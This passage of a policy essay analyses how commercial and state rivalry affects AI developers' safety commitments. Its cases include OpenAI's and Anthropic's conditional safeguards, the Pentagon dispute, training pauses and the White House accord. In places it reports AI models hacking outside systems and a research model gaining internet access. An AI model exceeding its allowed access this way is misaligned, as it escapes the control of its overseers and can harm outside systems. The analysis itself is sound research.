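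The reasoning resembles Tan's model, in which holding back prevents nothing if a rival will create the danger anyway. The last condition limits the damage. If every developer followed the same clause, none could weaken its safeguards below those of the least careful developer, so safeguards could not keep getting weaker. One reckless developer that ignored the clause could still lead the others to weaken theirs almost to its own level. The clause only permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, so it is evidence of what OpenAI thinks competition might do, not of any actual weakening. Brundage found in 2025 that Anthropic and DeepMind had also said they might relax their safeguards if others did.

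Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It had made that promise in the 2023 version of its policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry that it will not commit to following alone. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

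An appendix to the policy makes delay depend on Anthropic's position in the race:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
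- If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix contains no commitment to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that is most dangerous in several of the models. This closely matches the fourth prediction.

But Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued. It changed the rule in anticipation. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had little to do with racing. It said that tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that no company could achieve some of the stronger protections alone. RAND, for example, had concluded that nobody could yet secure models against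 the most capable states. The announcement mentions a shift in government policy towards competitiveness but doesn't name a foreign rival.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Gan's results support this only in some cases. Restraint by one of three similar laboratories lowers the risk, but a leading country that slows down near the end can raise it by letting a rival catch up.

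### The dispute over military use

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of a government pressing a developer to drop restrictions. The company sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

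The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

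The dispute is about what the government may do with a model, so it is more directly relevant to the powers people give to AI than to how carefully developers train it. But it could also increase the risk from racing, because if a company can lose government business by insisting on a restriction, its competitors have a reason not to insist on one.

The appeals court's reasoning may matter more for misalignment. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A supplier that gave up that ability to satisfy the government might be unable to correct a model that turned out to have the wrong goals.

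### Developers and governments that slowed down

Several events in 2026 are evidence against a simple version of the race channel. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

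OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

With these decisions, OpenAI risked falling behind close competitors, but the September pause and the shelving both came after it saw something go wrong. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Ignoring warnings but stopping after an incident fits Fudenberg and Koh's models fairly well, since firms in those models hold back only when the danger is high enough.

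The pauses were also short. In Gan's model, an 11-day delay at one of three racing laboratories would lower the industry's cumulative hazard by only about 0.01. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The US government also slowed a developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, even though it describes its framework as voluntary. The 19-day withdrawal suggests that the government cared about more than speed. But it could also have been part of the competition between states, because export controls exist mainly to keep technology away from foreign rivals.

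Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models. The order allows 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The shorter period fits the prediction of less testing. But Semafor quotes Politico calling it a victory for the AI industry, which suggests that domestic lobbying mattered at least as much as fear of a foreign rival.

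On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each developer of advanced models is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

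Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits might still lower the risk by leading companies to do more or better safety work. Turning the four layers of control into law would make them binding but would not limit speed.

That prediction would be wrong if the companies moved computing power away from capability research and kept it there, with no other obvious cause such as a shortage of money. Two months is too short to tell, and the accord does not require the companies to publish their audits. OpenAI showed little sign of slowing on the day of the signing, when it launched a range of products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

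All the signatories are American, so even a binding version of the accord would not limit competition between countries. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

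The proposal shows that at least one government responds to the danger by seeking cooperation. It is weak evidence about the United States and China, whose agreement would matter most. The compact's four subjects don't include a limit on speed, so in Gan's model it would probably slow a race little more than the accord would. Disclosure could help more in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where rivals hold back only if they can learn quickly enough what each other is doing.

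### Commercial rivalry and rivalry between states

Commercial rivalry explains most of these events at least as well as rivalry between states does. OpenAI's clause applies to any other leading developer, in any country, and Anthropic's appendix refers only to competitors. State rivalry is a more plausible cause where a government acted, as in the Pentagon dispute and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models. However, neither case shows a developer cutting its safety work to beat a foreign country.

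Companies also have commercial reasons to talk about foreign rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that wants lighter regulation or limits on its competitors can appeal to national security whether or not it fears China. How often companies mention China is therefore a poor measure of how much hostility between states affects them.

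Rivalry between states can also make safety rules harder to keep. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models protect them against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. States that joined such a regime would no longer count as threats to one another's models. Rivalry that keeps states out of the regime therefore raises the security a careful developer needs, and makes the developer more likely to decide it can't meet its own standard.

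### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers could compare companies that do defence work with companies that don't, before and after a sudden diplomatic or military shock. If A is the average testing time at the defence companies and B is the average at the others, the estimated effect of the shock is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

Suppose testing falls from 30 days to 20 at the defence companies and from 30 to 26 at the others. The four-day fall at the others represents commercial pressure and other trends that affect all the companies. Subtracting it from the ten-day fall at the defence companies gives an estimate of six days less testing.

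This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the shock, so researchers would need records from several earlier releases. They should also classify companies by the defence work they had before the shock. As the Pentagon dispute shows, a company can lose government work because it insists on restrictions. If researchers then counted it among the companies without defence work, that group would seem to have become more careful only because this company had joined it.

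The estimate could also be too small. If the defence companies speed up, their commercial competitors may speed up to keep pace, and the comparison would subtract that response as if it were unrelated to the shock. Hill and Stein's comparison of structural biologists has the same weakness.

The comparison also covers only six companies. Even if the three defence companies all cut testing more than the other three, this would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. Several shocks would give a better test than one.

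A naval collision would be a better shock to study than a new export ban on chips, because a ban could affect AI development directly. The 2026 war with Iran is a possible case, and the US military already uses Claude in Maven. But Iran is not a serious competitor in advanced AI, so the war should have little effect, through racing, on how carefully American companies train their models. If the defence companies did less testing, the armed forces' immediate needs would be a more likely cause than racing. A crisis over Taiwan would involve serious competitors in AI, but it would also threaten the supply of chips.

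Exact dates would be important because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the month the war with Iran began, and monthly data could make the war look like the cause. Such a thorough rewrite of the policy had probably been in preparation for longer. Researchers could date each change to within days because Anthropic publishes dated versions of its policy, including three more between April and May 2026 with the changes marked.

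A second study could compare how much American companies cut testing after a Chinese company releases a strong model and after an American company releases an equally strong one. If they cut more after the Chinese release, and the difference grew during a diplomatic crisis, commercial rivalry alone would not easily explain it. If they responded to both releases in the same way, even during a crisis, that would count against a separate effect of hostility between states.

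### Whether states are racing at all

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is far from clear that states are racing, although these studies assume they are. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the level of secrecy and control that marked the nuclear arms race. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which the paper compares with interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats in the past.

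American policy has not always been consistent with a race either. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would have a strong reason to block such sales.

There is also evidence that at least one side is racing or wants to. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper also cites an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Public statements are limited evidence in either direction, since a government could race in secret, or talk about racing in order to win support for an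 industry it wants to help anyway.

A false belief about a rival can by itself make a race dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose total safety if the runner-up's enmity is 0.3 or less. If the leader wrongly thinks the runner-up's enmity is 1, it cuts its safety level to 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 70 percent, even though the runner-up was never willing to take such risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that such a belief could also be self-fulfilling, because China may feel compelled to race if it thinks the United States is racing.

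Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer. In this view, the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when each state is unsure what the other has built and how it will respond. Moving through that period quickly and openly would leave less time for a fatal misjudgement. States could make their progress easier to verify by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use.

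Kreps's argument, however, is mainly about avoiding war. Speed might lower the risk of war while raising the risk of misalignment, as it does in Gan's model. Kreps also makes the benefit of speed depend on openness, which hostile states would find hard to agree on. If hostility made them develop AI both faster and more secretively, there would be little reason to expect that benefit.

### What experts expect

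Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method over three rounds in late 2025. Experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the highest-rated risk, dangerous capabilities. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 21.6 percent) that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 3.6 percent a year.

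This figure covers catastrophes in general, not misalignment specifically. In the study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or severe damage to institutions. Saeri and colleagues contrast such estimates with an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 3 percent for the whole century. The category also includes rivalry between companies as well as between states, so we can't tell from the result which worried the experts more.

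The experts estimated that if practical safety measures were put in place, the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics would fall by 40 to 70 percent, to between 5 and 10 percent. The chance of one from dangerous capabilities would stay above 10 percent. This suggests that the experts think people can do something about racing, but they assumed the measures were adopted and did not estimate how likely rivals were to adopt them.

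Neither of the study's scenarios was a war. To estimate the effect of conflict, researchers could ask forecasters for the probability of a misalignment catastrophe by 2035, first if the United States and China fight a war before 2030 and then if they don't. Answers of 12 and 10 percent would mean the forecasters expected about 21 percent more cumulative hazard with a war.

The forecasters might give a higher estimate for the scenario with war partly because they expect a world that goes to war to have been tense and careless already. Researchers could reduce this problem by describing the same level of tension in both questions and making war depend on whether an accident happens at sea. They could also ask about outcomes that become known sooner, such as how long developers will test their models in the year after a diplomatic crisis, and compare the forecasts with the actual testing times.
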